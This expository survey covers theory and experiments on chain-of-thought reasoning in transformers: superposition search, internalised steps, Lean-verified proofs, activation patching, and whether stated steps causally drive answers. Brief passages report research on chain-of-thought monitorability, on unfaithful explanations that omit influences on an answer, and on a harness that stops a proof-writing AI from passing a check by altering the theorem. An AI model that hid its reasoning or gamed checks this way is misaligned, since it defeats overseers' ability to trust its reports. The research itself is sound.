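When a model writes a step, it reduces its output vector to a single token and discards the rest. Hao et al. (2024) proposed feeding the vector itself back in as the next input. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, show how this can help with search. Their model receives a directed graph, a start and two candidate nodes, and must say which candidate the start can reach. The graph from the depth-first search example works here too, with an extra node f that a cannot reach:

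```
a → b, a → c, b → d, d → a, c → e, f → e        start: a    candidates: e, f
```

Let $u_v$ be the vector for node $v$. The model starts with $u_a$, and its next two steps are

$$t_1=\frac{u_a+u_b+u_c}{\sqrt3},\qquad t_2=\frac{u_a+u_b+u_c+u_d+u_e}{\sqrt5}.$$

Each step is a superposition, a sum of the vectors for every node reached so far. These vectors are at right angles to one another, so the network can still detect which ones are in the sum. After two steps, compared with six moves for depth-first search, the sum contains e but not f, so the answer is e.

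Zhu and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that performs breadth-first search, following all routes through a graph one step further at the same time. The first layer copies each edge's source and target to one position. The second attends to every edge whose source is in the current vector and adds the edge's target to that vector. A feed-forward layer then removes noise and gives the remaining nodes equal weight. The search needs at most as many steps as the graph's diameter, the greatest distance between two connected nodes.

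For comparison, Zhu and colleagues cite a method with written steps that takes order $n^2$ steps on a graph with $n$ nodes, and they leave open whether fewer would be enough. Ma and Sojoudi's depth-first search has since narrowed the gap. It enters and leaves each node at most once, so it takes fewer than $2n$ moves. A vector step also holds far more information than a token. It records whether the search has reached each node, and keeping the node vectors at right angles to one another requires at least $n$ dimensions.

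In experiments on graphs where the answer was three or four steps away, a two-layer model with continuous steps was almost always right. With written steps, the same model was right about 75 percent of the time and a 12-layer model 83 percent. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. But the written chains were direct paths to the answer, so the comparison doesn't include a model that had learned to backtrack.

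### Why the other branches survive training

The continuous model also trained on only one correct path per graph, yet its vectors contained the other branches. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, offer an explanation. They follow a single number, $\mu$, which measures how strongly a node in the current vector attracts attention to the edges that start there. For each node, they count the edges that lead to it from nodes already reached. If $d_\star$ is this count for the next node on the training path, gradient flow gives

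$$\frac{d\mu}{dt}=\frac{\eta}{n\sqrt K}\,\big(d_\star-F(\mu)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $K$ is the number of nodes reached so far, and $F(\mu)$ is the average count, weighted by the probability the model gives each node. A larger $\mu$ favours nodes with many incoming edges, so $F$ rises with $\mu$. Training stops changing $\mu$ when $F$ equals $d_\star$.

Suppose r leads to p and q, p and q both lead to x, and q also leads to y, in a graph with 20 nodes. The training path continues to y. The search has reached r, p and q, so the count is 2 for x and 1 for y. At $\mu=0$, y is no more likely than a node the search can't reach. As $\mu$ grows, y gains on those nodes, but x gains more. The formula balances at $\mu\approx2.4$, where x has a probability of 32 percent, y has 8 percent, and each node the search can't reach has 2 percent. Raising $\mu$ further would make y less likely,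 because too much of the probability would go to x.

$\mu$ grows without limit if no node has a higher count than the one on the training path, or if training accepts every reachable node as a correct next step. Zhu and colleagues argue that a bounded $\mu$ produces superposition because it keeps the model from committing to the node with the most incoming edges. But in their simplified model, whose attention has no softmax, any positive $\mu$ keeps every reachable node in the vector, and x always receives twice as much new weight as y. The bound therefore matters for the predicted probabilities, and perhaps for attention with softmax, but the simplified model keeps every reachable node without it.

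The proof also assumes that the first layer already copies the edges and that the previous vector is a perfect superposition. A separate theorem shows that the model then learns to pick the right candidate from the final vector, provided the weights in that vector are not much more uneven than in training. In an experiment with an ordinary two-layer transformer, the attention score for edges on the search frontier rose and then levelled off after about 125 passes through the data, as predicted. When training accepted any node within reach, the score kept rising. The model trained on single paths answered 96.2 percent of the test questions correctly.

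### How much depth the absorbed steps need

Each continuous step passes through all the layers again, so a longer chain gets more computation. A model that has absorbed its steps has only one pass, but Tsilivis and colleagues found that it often needs far fewer layers than steps. They trained four-layer transformers on state tracking with 15, 20 and 25 steps. Training succeeded with written steps but failed with final answers alone. Gradually removing the written steps often produced a model that answered directly with over 95 percent accuracy, and some runs with single-layer models also succeeded. For a fixed number of weights, wide networks absorbed the steps more often than deep ones, and networks with 25 layers did poorly.

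Shallow networks can do this by combining operations in pairs, as in the parallel method for permutations. Earlier work shows that for any fixed set of states, about $\log T$ layers are enough for $T$ steps. But unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal, no transformer of fixed depth can compose permutations of five objects over chains of every length without writing the steps. The shortcut also relies on a small set of states, and complexity theorists don't expect every long computation to have a shortcut.

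Learning to work without written steps made the models less reliable on unusual inputs. Tsilivis and colleagues tested them on lists whose totals were unusually high or low, and accuracy fell as training removed more steps. They suspect this happens because the network has to learn the remainder of a sum of many numbers at once. If it adds 25 random numbers from 0 to 2 before taking the remainder, nearly all the totals in training are between 13 and 37, so it has few examples of other totals to learn from. A model that writes its steps only has to learn nine cases, one for each combination of three states and three numbers, and all nine appear constantly in training. The parity proof avoids the problem because its zigzag function is already correct for every total.

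How easily a model learns to stop writing the steps also depends on the operation. This was harder for counting modulo 11 or 13 than for counting modulo 14, 15 or 16. A network can count modulo 12 by tracking the remainders for 3 and 4 separately, which takes a width proportional to 3 + 4 = 7, but a prime such as 11 can't be split this way. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that the smaller networks exist and conjecture that training finds them more easily because of their size. They also found that the steps don't always have to be removed gradually. When they trained a model on a mixture of full and shortened chains, with a hint about the length, it could learn both to answer directly and to write out every step.

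Current language models can also do some reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that this ability improves as pretraining lowers a model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, and that some architecture changes also improve it. The theory alone does not explain why the ability improves with pretraining. The parity proofs rely on labelled steps and a training schedule that removes them, and the depth results concern what a network could compute rather than what it learns from predicting ordinary text.

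## How are the proofs and the mechanisms checked?

Checking that a proof about training is correct does little to show whether ordinary networks use the mechanism it describes, and finding the mechanism in trained networks does little to show that the proof has no gaps. Neither check shows whether the result holds without the simplifying assumptions that made the proof possible.

### Reading a long proof

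Most of these papers state each main result twice, first as an informal theorem in the introduction and later as a formal theorem that adds the conditions. For example, Yu Huang and colleagues (2025) first state informally that training on short chains is enough to handle much longer ones, and give the limits on the number of states only in the formal version. A short proof sketch usually follows, with the full proof in an appendix.

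The appendices are long, and the one by Ran-Milo and colleagues runs to Lemma 68. Lemma 67 bounds the time by which a growing probability must reach a given level. The proof divides this bound by a constant $d$ that does not appear in the lemma's formula, and the next lines are right only if $d=1$. This slip is harmless, since deleting $d$ repairs the proof. But reviewers with a few weeks and several papers can easily miss such a line, and they cannot tell in advance which slips are harmless. For example, in an inequality in the appendix by Ma and Sojoudi, two terms look small enough to ignore, but according to a note there, the step fails without a further fact that controls them.

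Reviewers can judge whether the assumptions are reasonable, whether the main idea is plausible and whether the result is new. They have more trouble confirming that every condition and constant still fits after dozens of proof steps. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, calls informal review unreliable for this.

### What a proof checker certifies

Ma and Sojoudi released proofs of all their theoretical results in Lean 4, a programming language in which proofs are written as code. Lean accepts the code only if every step follows from the definitions and axioms. Authors can mark a gap with the word `sorry`, so a project that compiles without it has no acknowledged gaps. The printed proof about graph search runs past equation 260, and a check like this removes most of the risk of an algebra mistake.

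People still have to read the definitions, because Lean cannot check whether they describe the intended transformer or the intended training. The definition of gradient flow needs particular care because the loss has kinks, where a ReLU switches on and the gradient jumps. At a kink, Ma and Sojoudi allow any weighted average of the directions on either side. The choice of direction matters when all the trainable weights start out equal, because training then begins exactly on a kink. In exact arithmetic, the backtracking head then never activates if the slope of ReLU at zero is set to 0, as in common software, but it can if the slope is set to 1. The theorem avoids this problem by starting training slightly to one side of the kink.

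Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, assigns a derivative of 0 wherever a function has none. A careless formal version of a proof could therefore describe a different training process, and Lean would report no error.

A Lean proof's axioms also need checking. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) proves all five of its results in Lean without `sorry`, but it assumes several standard theorems as axioms because Mathlib lacks them in a convenient form. Those theorems may well be true, but Lean has not checked them. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. Three of Lean's axioms are standard in ordinary mathematics, and any others need a separate justification.

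A hypothesis can also hide a gap, as happened in Zhu's work on training. Zhu studies a very wide two-layer network and proves that, with high probability over the starting weights, its errors on the training examples shrink exponentially:

$$\|r(t)\|^2\le\|y\|^2e^{-\lambda_0t/2}.$$

Here $r(t)$ lists the errors at time $t$, $y$ lists the correct answers, and $\lambda_0$ is a positive number that depends on the inputs. The argument looks circular because the errors shrink at this rate as long as the weights move little, and the weights move little if the errors shrink fast enough.

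The version that Zhu submitted for review assumed the bound on the weights' movement instead of proving it, so Lean accepted a proof that was missing one of its hard parts. Some of the printed code also differed from the code that Lean had checked. A script now copies the printed code from the source. The corrected version proves the bound by considering the first moment at which it could fail, and it also proves that gradient flow has exactly one solution. By contrast, *How Far Can a Trainable Frequency Move?* (2026), which has Lean proofs about training quantum models, assumes that a solution exists and checks two further conditions outside Lean.

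Formalization improved one step of Zhu's result. Lean required an explicit bound on the variance of the random starting weights' contribution, which showed that the usual bound was loose. A sharper bound cut the estimated width needed for that step by a factor of 36 to 53 in tests with 16 training examples. The full theorem doesn't use the sharper bound yet, and for 16 examples it still needs at least $2.5\times10^{15}$ neurons, which Zhu acknowledges is far beyond practical widths. Readers still have to judge whether a theorem confirmed by Lean covers the networks they care about.

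### When the formal proof takes another route

A formal proof can differ from the printed one even when the theorem is stated faithfully. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean an argument that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative for $x\ge-1$ because it equals $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. The conclusion is true, but the correct factorization is $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorization. Anyone who saw only that the code compiled might have thought the original argument was sound.

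Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time. To control one expression, the paper uses four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem uses five. The Lean proof establishes the final theorem but doesn't certify every lemma in the paper.

The difference matters for reasoning puzzles because the lemmas often describe the mechanism. Yu Huang and colleagues (2025), for example, explain inside their proof why one group of attention weights starts growing before another, so a Lean proof that covered only the final result on chain length could leave that explanation unchecked. Ma and Sojoudi instead state the growth rates of the attention weights in their theorem, so a faithful formal version of the theorem certifies those rates.

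Some projects try to keep the printed proof and its Lean version consistent. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) links every equation and named proof step to its Lean counterpart, and a script compares its five main theorems with recorded statements. The paper warns that a linked formula may be more general than the printed one. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026) fixes the main statements and permitted axioms in advance, then rebuilds and rechecks the whole proof. This prevents an AI that writes the proof from passing the check by changing the theorem.

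*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) formalizes its two central theorems and argues that Lean proofs should become more common in machine learning theory, especially for self-contained results about toy models. Puzzle theorems fit that description. But most of the shared groundwork for such proofs covers how well a learner generalizes from a sample, not how training proceeds. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) is an early example. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, built a larger library and found unstated assumptions in standard textbooks. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, provide a framework that handles both exact and rounded arithmetic, so it can connect a theorem about real numbers to a network that runs on a computer.

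### What an attention map can show

An attention map is a grid that shows how much each position attends to every other. In the map that Yu Huang and colleagues (2025) published for five-step LEGO puzzles, one bright diagonal band falls on the current answer clause and another on the next predicate clause, as the theory predicts.

But the predicate clauses were in chain order, so the one the model needed was always exactly five places back. The second band would look the same whether the model matched variable names or counted places. Shuffling the clauses separates these explanations. Here is the earlier two-step example with its predicate clauses swapped, after the model has written `b = 2`:

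`c = b + 3, b = a + 1, a = 1, b = 2`

After the clauses are shuffled, a model that matches variable names retrieves `c = b + 3` and gets 5. A model that always looks two places back, which works in the original order, retrieves `b = a + 1` and gets 3. When Yu Huang and colleagues shuffled the clauses, the model attended to the clause with the matching variable rather than to a fixed position.

The architecture practically guarantees this outcome. In a single attention layer without positional encoding, a clause's score depends only on its content and on the querying clause, so moving it cannot change its share of attention. The shuffle makes the map easier to interpret, but the theory could hardly have failed this test. The test would be more informative for a network with positional encoding or several layers, which could have learned either rule.

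Attention maps don't show whether the model uses what it retrieves. On long chains with cyclic operations, for instance, attention to the answer clauses fell sharply without any visible loss of accuracy.

### Changing the network's activations

Changing a component and seeing what happens to the answer is a better way to find out whether it matters. Yifan Zhang, Du and colleagues did this in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025), using GPT-2-style transformers that write out every state. In one of their tasks, the operations are the 60 even permutations of five objects and the state is the full arrangement of the objects, so there are also 60 states. This task is as hard for a parallel machine as the one with all 120 permutations.

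Their method is activation patching. They run the network on one prompt, whose correct next state is $q$, and on another, whose correct next state is $q'$. They then repeat the first run but replace the output of one attention head or feed-forward layer with its output from the second run. If that component matters, $q$ should become less likely and $q'$ more likely. With $P$ for the probabilities before the swap and $P^*$ for those after it, the effect is

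$$\tfrac12\left[\frac{P^*(q')-P(q')}{P(q')}+\frac{P(q)-P^*(q)}{P^*(q)}\right].$$

Suppose $q$ falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and $q'$ rises from 0.01 to 0.5. The term for $q'$ is 49 and the term for $q$ is 2, so the effect, which is their average, is 25.5. The measure is very sensitive to how small $q'$ was at first, so it is better for ranking components than for measuring how much of the answer each one explains.

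The largest effects came from the first feed-forward layer, at the position of the next operation, and from the last few feed-forward layers, at the position where the model writes its answer. Individual attention heads had little effect. Attention must still carry the operation to the answer position, and Yifan Zhang and colleagues found heads that do so. Swapping one head at a time can miss their role if several heads do this together.

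They then looked at individual neurons. The final feed-forward layer accounted for 72 percent of the rise in the correct state's score. They could match 90.0 percent of its neurons to a particular state, compared with 79.6 and 38.7 percent in the two layers before it. Each next state can be reached from 60 combinations of operation and current state, and 15.5 percent of the final layer's neurons responded to exactly the 60 combinations for their state.

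The one-layer theorem for simply transitive operations also has neurons that promote particular answers, but each of them learns a single combination. A neuron that only adds a weight for the operation to a weight for the current state could not separate all 60 combinations from the rest. If two combinations lead to the same state, swapping their operations gives two that lead elsewhere. The neuron's inputs for the swapped pair add up to the same total as its inputs for the original pair, so it cannot exceed a threshold for both original combinations and stay below it for both swapped ones. Earlier layers of the trained network must therefore have already partly combined the operation with the state.

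To test whether the network treats all routes to a state alike, Yifan Zhang and colleagues compared the sets of active neurons, $N$ and $N'$, for pairs of prompts:

$$\text{compression}=\frac{|N\cap N'|}{|N\cup N'|},\qquad
\text{distinction}=1-\frac{|N\cap N'|}{|N\cup N'|}.$$

Compression compares prompts that lead to the same state, and distinction compares prompts that lead to different states. If two prompts each activate 100 neurons and share 98 of them, compression is 98/102, or 0.96. Both measures averaged close to 1. The researchers conclude that the network contains a finite automaton, with a separate group of neurons for each state. The causal evidence is weaker for these individual groups than for whole layers, because the patching experiments tested layers, while the overlap between neurons is a correlation.

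Researchers can also change the written steps, which doesn't require access to the network's activations. Corrupting any state in the chain except the latest left predictions almost perfect, while corrupting the latest cut accuracy to 1.7 percent. These results fit a rule that uses only the latest state and the next operation, but accuracy is a crude measure of whether the model follows it. A model that applied the operation exactly to a wrong state would always give a wrong answer, whereas 1.7 percent is about one in 60, the rate of random guessing. Measuring how often the output is correct for the corrupted state would show whether the model still applied the rule. After training on chains with such errors, the model got 89.6 percent right, so the mechanism depends on the training data as well as the task.

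### Dropping the assumptions

Experiments rarely reproduce a theorem's setting exactly, and each difference can test an assumption. Ran-Milo and colleagues set a good example by listing the assumptions behind their theorems on the two-chain task, saying which ones they consider inessential, and training a one-layer network without those.

| Theorem | Experiment | What the change tests |
|---|---|---|
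| Exact averages over all rollouts | Sampled rollouts | Whether noise in the gradient prevents learning |
| Infinitely small steps | The optimizer Adam | Whether the result depends on the training method |
| Only attention weights change | Attention and value weights change together | Whether the fixed weights did part of the work |
| An initial preference for forward steps | Random weights close to zero | Whether the model needs a head start |
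| A mask rules out some outputs | No mask | Whether the mask prevented essential mistakes |
| Only easy and hard puzzles | All starting points equally likely | Whether puzzles of medium difficulty cause trouble |

Adam is a common variant of gradient descent that rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. Ran-Milo's network still solved nearly every puzzle, mostly by walking directly to the end. Because all these assumptions were dropped at once, this one success shows that none of them is essential at that size. If training had failed, the researchers would have needed more runs to find out why.

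The theorems describe how training time grows with the length of the chain, but the experiments used chains of at most 12 vertices. The one-layer test of what happens without easy puzzles used chains of only five vertices, too short to reveal exponential growth. The researchers also capped solutions at one token more than the number of vertices in a chain, so 13 tokens for the longest. If the cap applied during training as well as testing, it alone would have favoured direct walks, because a long detour could never earn the reward. The theorem explains this preference without assuming a cap.

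The researchers tested the role of prior skill separately, using a 100-million-parameter language model that had already learned from written solutions to arithmetic problems with up to about ten operations. This is closer to the head start that the theorem assumes. They then trained the model with an outcome reward and gave it 128 attempts at each 20-operation problem. It solved 43 percent of them after training only on 20-operation problems and 85 percent after training on a mixture of 10 to 20 operations.

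Ma and Sojoudi changed their assumptions more selectively. Their proof keeps the weights symmetric by averaging over every assignment of names to nodes. In one experiment, each update instead used only 128 random assignments. In two of the four weight tables, the asymmetric part grew to 70 to 90 percent of the table's size early in training, but later fell below 0.1 percent. With at least 8,192 assignments per update, it never exceeded 3 percent. Sampling therefore affected early training but not the outcome. The first layer stayed fixed throughout, so these experiments don't show whether both layers can learn together.

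A change between the theorem and the experiment can also make the task easier. Yu Huang and colleagues (2025) prove their theorem for one attention head, which has to balance its attention between the predicate clause and the answer clause, but their experiments use two heads. Each could specialize in one clause, so success doesn't confirm that a single head would learn to balance its attention. Switching from teacher forcing to rollouts, however, makes the test stricter.

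The assumption that operations have variable names, as they do in LEGO puzzles, may matter more. Yifan Zhang and colleagues trained a transformer without positional encoding on problems with up to 20 operations. It solved 99 percent of problems with 20 operations, 24 percent with 24 and none with 30. All their tasks are simply transitive, the case in which the one-layer theorem predicts good length generalization. But the tasks have no variable names, so the model must find the next operation by its place in the list. The names in a LEGO puzzle may therefore account for much of the length generalization.

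### A checklist for readers

- Which quantities does the formal theorem assume are very large, and how large are they in the experiments?
- Which weights change during training, and which did the researchers fix?
- What can the model already do before training starts?
- Does the reported accuracy come from teacher forcing or from rollouts?
- If there is a Lean proof, do its definitions, hypotheses and axioms match the printed theorem, and does it cover the lemmas that explain the mechanism?
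- Could a simpler rule, such as counting places, produce the same attention map?
- Did anyone change the supposed mechanism, and did the answer change in the predicted way?
- Which assumptions do the theorem and the experiments still share?

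## How much do the results say about real language models?

The assumptions a theorem shares with its experiments are the most likely to fail in a language model. Most puzzle theorems describe a small network that learns one task from scratch and must write out every step to solve it. A language model has many layers and a long training history, and it can often reach the answer another way.

### One proof for each puzzle

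Nearly every theorem about training on a puzzle has needed its own proof, and a small change in the puzzle can require starting the proof over. Separate proofs for LEGO chains, trees and graph search give little idea of what happens when one network learns thousands of tasks with the same weights.

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, prove one theorem for a whole class of tasks. In a block-list task, the context is a list of short blocks of tokens, and the model predicts the next token of the last block:

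`[a b] [c d] [e f] [c`

The answer is d because d followed c earlier. The class also includes lookups that pass through several blocks in turn, as in a LEGO chain, and lookups that match a longer phrase.

The proof relies on symmetry. Swapping c and e everywhere in the example, including the answer, gives another valid example. When tokens are interchangeable like this, the average gradient does not distinguish between them. Ma and Sojoudi use the same kind of argument to reduce their search model to eight numbers. Musat and colleagues add a symmetry of position by placing random gaps between blocks, so that only the order within a block matters.

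They prove that if the weights start within a small set of symmetric patterns, gradient descent on the average loss keeps them in that set. Mathematicians call such a set an invariant manifold. Each dimension of the manifold has a simple meaning, such as "attend to the previous token". For a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer, the manifold has 28 dimensions, and only four of them grow much during training.

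Three of the four dimensions form an induction head, a well-known mechanism for copying from context. In the example, the first layer attends to the previous token, which leaves a record of c at the position of d. The second layer attends to the position whose record matches the current token, c, and the output layer copies the token there, d. The fourth dimension is a memorized pairing, which predicts the usual partner of c regardless of context.

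The memorized pairing develops first and leaves the induction head with less to learn from. Its gradient shrinks to a fraction

$$f_r+(1-f_r)f_v$$

of what it would otherwise be. Here $f_r$ is the share of questions about tokens too rare to memorize, and $f_v$ is the share of the remaining questions in which the answer differs from the usual partner. If both are 10 percent, the induction head gets 19 percent of its normal gradient. This helps to explain earlier experiments in which models learned to use their context sooner when the data contained many rare tokens and varied pairings. Musat and colleagues also trained a network while forcing its weights back onto these four dimensions after every update, and it learned at much the same pace as an unrestricted one.

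The theorem doesn't cover networks that start outside the manifold, as randomly initialized ones do. In the experiments, ordinary training moved the weights towards the manifold, but Musat and colleagues do not prove that it always does. Their main analysis also leaves out feed-forward layers and fixes the value matrices, though they outline how to remove both restrictions.

The larger gap for chain-of-thought reasoning is that the model predicts one token without writing any intermediate steps. The class also suits retrieval better than the update rule. Variable names in a LEGO puzzle can be swapped, but swapping the numbers 2 and 5 would break the addition table. The method can allow for fixed relations like this, but the fewer swaps a task permits, the more quantities a proof has to track. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) ranks retrieval,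 where nothing changes once it is written, below tasks that update a state without restriction.

Each proof about chain-of-thought still covers only one task. *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* (October 2026) again used an invariant manifold, this one with just two coordinates, but derived it only for k-nearest neighbor prediction.

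### Models with many layers and a past

The proof by Musat and colleagues also assumes that the vectors for different tokens are at right angles to one another, which isn't true in real language models. The smallest version of GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and vectors of 768 numbers, so at most 768 of the vectors can be at right angles to one another. Musat and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that random vectors in high dimensions are nearly at right angles, but their theorem doesn't bound the effect of the remaining overlap.

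In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) fine-tuned pretrained GPT-2 and Pythia models on a task from this literature. The model received a list of 100 permutations of three or five objects and had to output the arrangement after each one, in a single pass.

If the network applied one permutation per layer, its third layer would contain the correct arrangement for only about the first three permutations. If it combined neighbouring permutations in pairs, the number of permutations covered would double with each layer. The researchers trained small classifiers to read the arrangement from each layer and swapped activations between runs. In some models, the results of both tests matched the pairwise method. Other models first computed whether the final arrangement took an odd or even number of swaps, which rules out half the possibilities, and then used a similar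 pairwise method to identify the arrangement among those left.

Neither mechanism works step by step, and Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence of a model that did. This doesn't contradict the theorems about chain of thought, because these models never read back a state they had written. A 12-layer network that applied one permutation per layer could not have reached the end of a 100-item list anyway. The result supports the theory of how a network can internalize its steps, which also relies on combining operations in pairs. Yifan Zhang and colleagues, whose model used only the latest state and the next operation, provide better evidence about networks that write out every state.

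Earlier training influenced which mechanism Pythia models learned. Those that had already trained on ordinary text usually learned the purely pairwise method, while those trained from scratch usually learned the method that starts with odd and even. GPT-2 models were split about evenly between the two methods with or without earlier training, and sometimes two runs that differed only in the order of the data led to different methods. The purely pairwise models generally handled longer lists better, but both kinds were nearly perfect up to about the training length and then failed abruptly.

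Most theorems about puzzles follow training from one convenient starting point to one mechanism. Here the same task and architecture led to two different mechanisms. Musat and colleagues found something similar in three-layer networks, which can form an induction head from any two of their layers. Small changes in the starting weights could change which two layers formed it. A theorem can therefore describe a mechanism correctly without predicting which mechanism a language model will have.

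### Learning to write steps and learning to answer

In a LEGO chain, the model needs each written value to compute the next one, but a language model might write a plausible step and get its answer some other way. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues, 2025) examines how answers and written steps develop together in a 12-layer transformer trained from scratch.

The data describe 1,000 invented items. The training data included every individual fact about all of them, such as an item's height or what it was related to, but included examples of combining facts for only 90 percent of the items. The test used the other 10 percent. One version of the model was trained to write the relevant facts before its answer, and the other to answer directly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the held-out items after 200,000 training updates.

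| Task | With steps | Without steps |
|---|---|---|
| Find the largest or smallest of three items | 96 | 91 |
| Sort three items | 92 | 18 |
| Sort four items | 83 | 4 |
| Follow two relations in turn | 100 | 0 |
| Find the one item that meets two conditions | 1 | 0 |

All the models were perfect on the items they had practised with. Written steps helped most with following relations, the task most like a LEGO chain. They didn't help in the last task because the final step, finding the item common to two lists, was still too hard. The model listed the candidates for each condition correctly 93 percent of the time but almost never found the common item.

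Pengmei and colleagues describe the learning curves with a formula,

$$\text{accuracy}(t)=\frac{L}{1+\exp\big(-k\,(\log_{10}t-\log_{10}t_0)\big)},$$

where $t$ is the number of updates, $L$ is the accuracy the curve levels off at, $t_0$ is the time it takes to get halfway there, and $k$ sets the steepness. For sorting three items with steps, the fit gives $L=0.906$, $k=6.45$ and $t_0=55{,}000$. Accuracy is then 5 percent after 20,000 updates, 45 percent after 55,000 and 76 percent after 100,000. With five items, $t_0$ rises to 118,000 and $L$ falls to about 0.8. Forner and colleagues derived their curves from the training equations, whereas this one is a fit to the results, so it summarizes the pace of learning without explaining it.

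On comparing and sorting tasks, Pengmei and colleagues also tracked how often the model's answer was correct and how often both its answer and its steps were correct. The gap between the two rates was close to zero at first, widened in the middle of training and then closed. They conclude that the model finds a shortcut to the answer before it learns to follow its own steps.

Guessing explains part of this gap. A model that has learned only to name one of the three items will pick the largest a third of the time, whatever steps it writes. For sorting, answers earned partial credit but full responses did not, so partly correct answers also widen the gap. The measure shows only whether steps and answers are correct together. Researchers have to change a step and see whether the answer changes to find out whether the model uses that step.

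### Do the steps drive the answer?

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, made such a change in two pretrained models, on a task very close to LEGO. Each prompt lists facts about invented words, in the form "The r of X is Y", and the model has to follow two to six of them in turn, stating each word it reaches. For every step, the researchers made a second prompt in which that step leads to a different word, then copied the model's activations for that word into the original run. If the model relies on the step, its answer should change to a particular word known in advance.

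In Qwen3-4B, replacing activations at the written steps changed the answer to the predicted word 77 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent when the same activations were put at a random position. Changing the activations for the underlying fact in the prompt produced the predicted word 83 percent of the time, so the written steps account for most of the effect this method can detect. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its written steps. Its answer changed to the predicted word 55 percent of the time overall, with the rate falling from 68 percent on two-step problems to 30 percent on six-step ones.

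Editing the word in the written step changed Qwen3-4B's answer 88 percent of the time. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing, the usual test, overstates how much models rely on their steps. But swapping activations at one layer leaves the original word in the text, and later steps can still use it through earlier layers. That would make the 77 percent from swapping an underestimate of the model's reliance on its steps.

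Editing the reasoning text has another weakness when the last step already states the answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), corrupting that step made accuracy collapse on commonsense questions, while corrupting the reasoning just before it changed accuracy only from 82 to 83 percent. A test that changes the last step may therefore measure how much the model copies the stated answer.

Language models rely less on their reasoning steps when a problem is easy for them. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted an error into one step of a correct solution, removed everything after that step and let the model continue. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B-IT.

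| Questions | Normal accuracy | Wrong answer after the error |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The kind of error differed between the first set and the other two, but the gap in wrong answers was even larger when Jia and Mu changed only numbers. In that case, 3.9 percent of answers were wrong on school mathematics, compared with 64.5 percent on a harder arithmetic task. Fewer errors got through overall with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained specifically to reason.

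These results seem to conflict with those for Qwen3-1.7B, which relied on its steps less as problems got longer, but the two tests count different things. Jia and Mu count any wrong answer, and a model near the limit of its ability may go wrong after any disruption. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane count only the answer that follows from the changed step. A model that recovers from an inserted error may have read the step and noticed the mistake, so recovery doesn't show that the model never used the step.

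Scalena, Candussio and colleagues found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) that reasoning models often settle on an answer well before they stop writing. Stopping them at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55 percent with almost no loss of performance. In a LEGO chain, by contrast, the final value depends on every step before it. Models can also do part of their reasoning without writing it down. The theorems should therefore apply best where a model can't get the answer without writing out its steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier studies in which written reasoning tended to be faithful under this condition.

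Even a model that uses every step it writes may leave out something that influenced its answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) distinguishes whether the answer depends on the steps from whether the steps include what in the prompt affected the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment in which reordering the options in multiple-choice questions lowered accuracy by up to 36 percent, but the models' explanations never mentioned the order. Theorems about the puzzles don't address the second question, because the puzzles contain no hints or biases that a model could fail to mention.

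### Reasoning outside the training data

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) used a puzzle to argue that chain of thought mostly reproduces patterns from training. The puzzle has two operations on short strings of letters. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so LAMP becomes YNZC, and the other moves the first letter to the end, so LAMP becomes AMPL. Each problem applies two operations in turn, and the model writes the intermediate string before its answer.

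Two operations, changing the letters and moving the first letter to the end, give four possible two-step sequences. When models trained on three of these sequences were tested on the fourth, only 0.01 percent of their full solutions were correct. For example, changing the letters twice should turn LAMP into YNZC and back into LAMP. A model that wasn't trained on this sequence would write YNZC correctly but then tend to move the first letter to the end, as in a sequence from its training, and answer NZCY.

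Models also made the opposite error, giving right answers after wrong steps. The two operations can be applied in either order with the same result, so LAMP becomes NZCY both ways. When models trained on only one order were asked for the other, they wrote the intermediate string for the order they had trained on. Their steps were all wrong, but an outcome reward could not have corrected the models because their answers were all right.

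The models also failed on strings one letter longer or shorter than those in training, and on numbers of operations they had not seen. Noise in the prompt lowered accuracy too. Zhao and colleagues support their interpretation with a theorem. If the loss is never more than $B$, and $\Delta$ measures how much the test problems differ from the training problems, from 0 (the same distribution) to 1 (no overlap), then

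$$\text{test loss}\;\le\;\text{training loss}+2B\Delta+\text{a term for limited data}.$$

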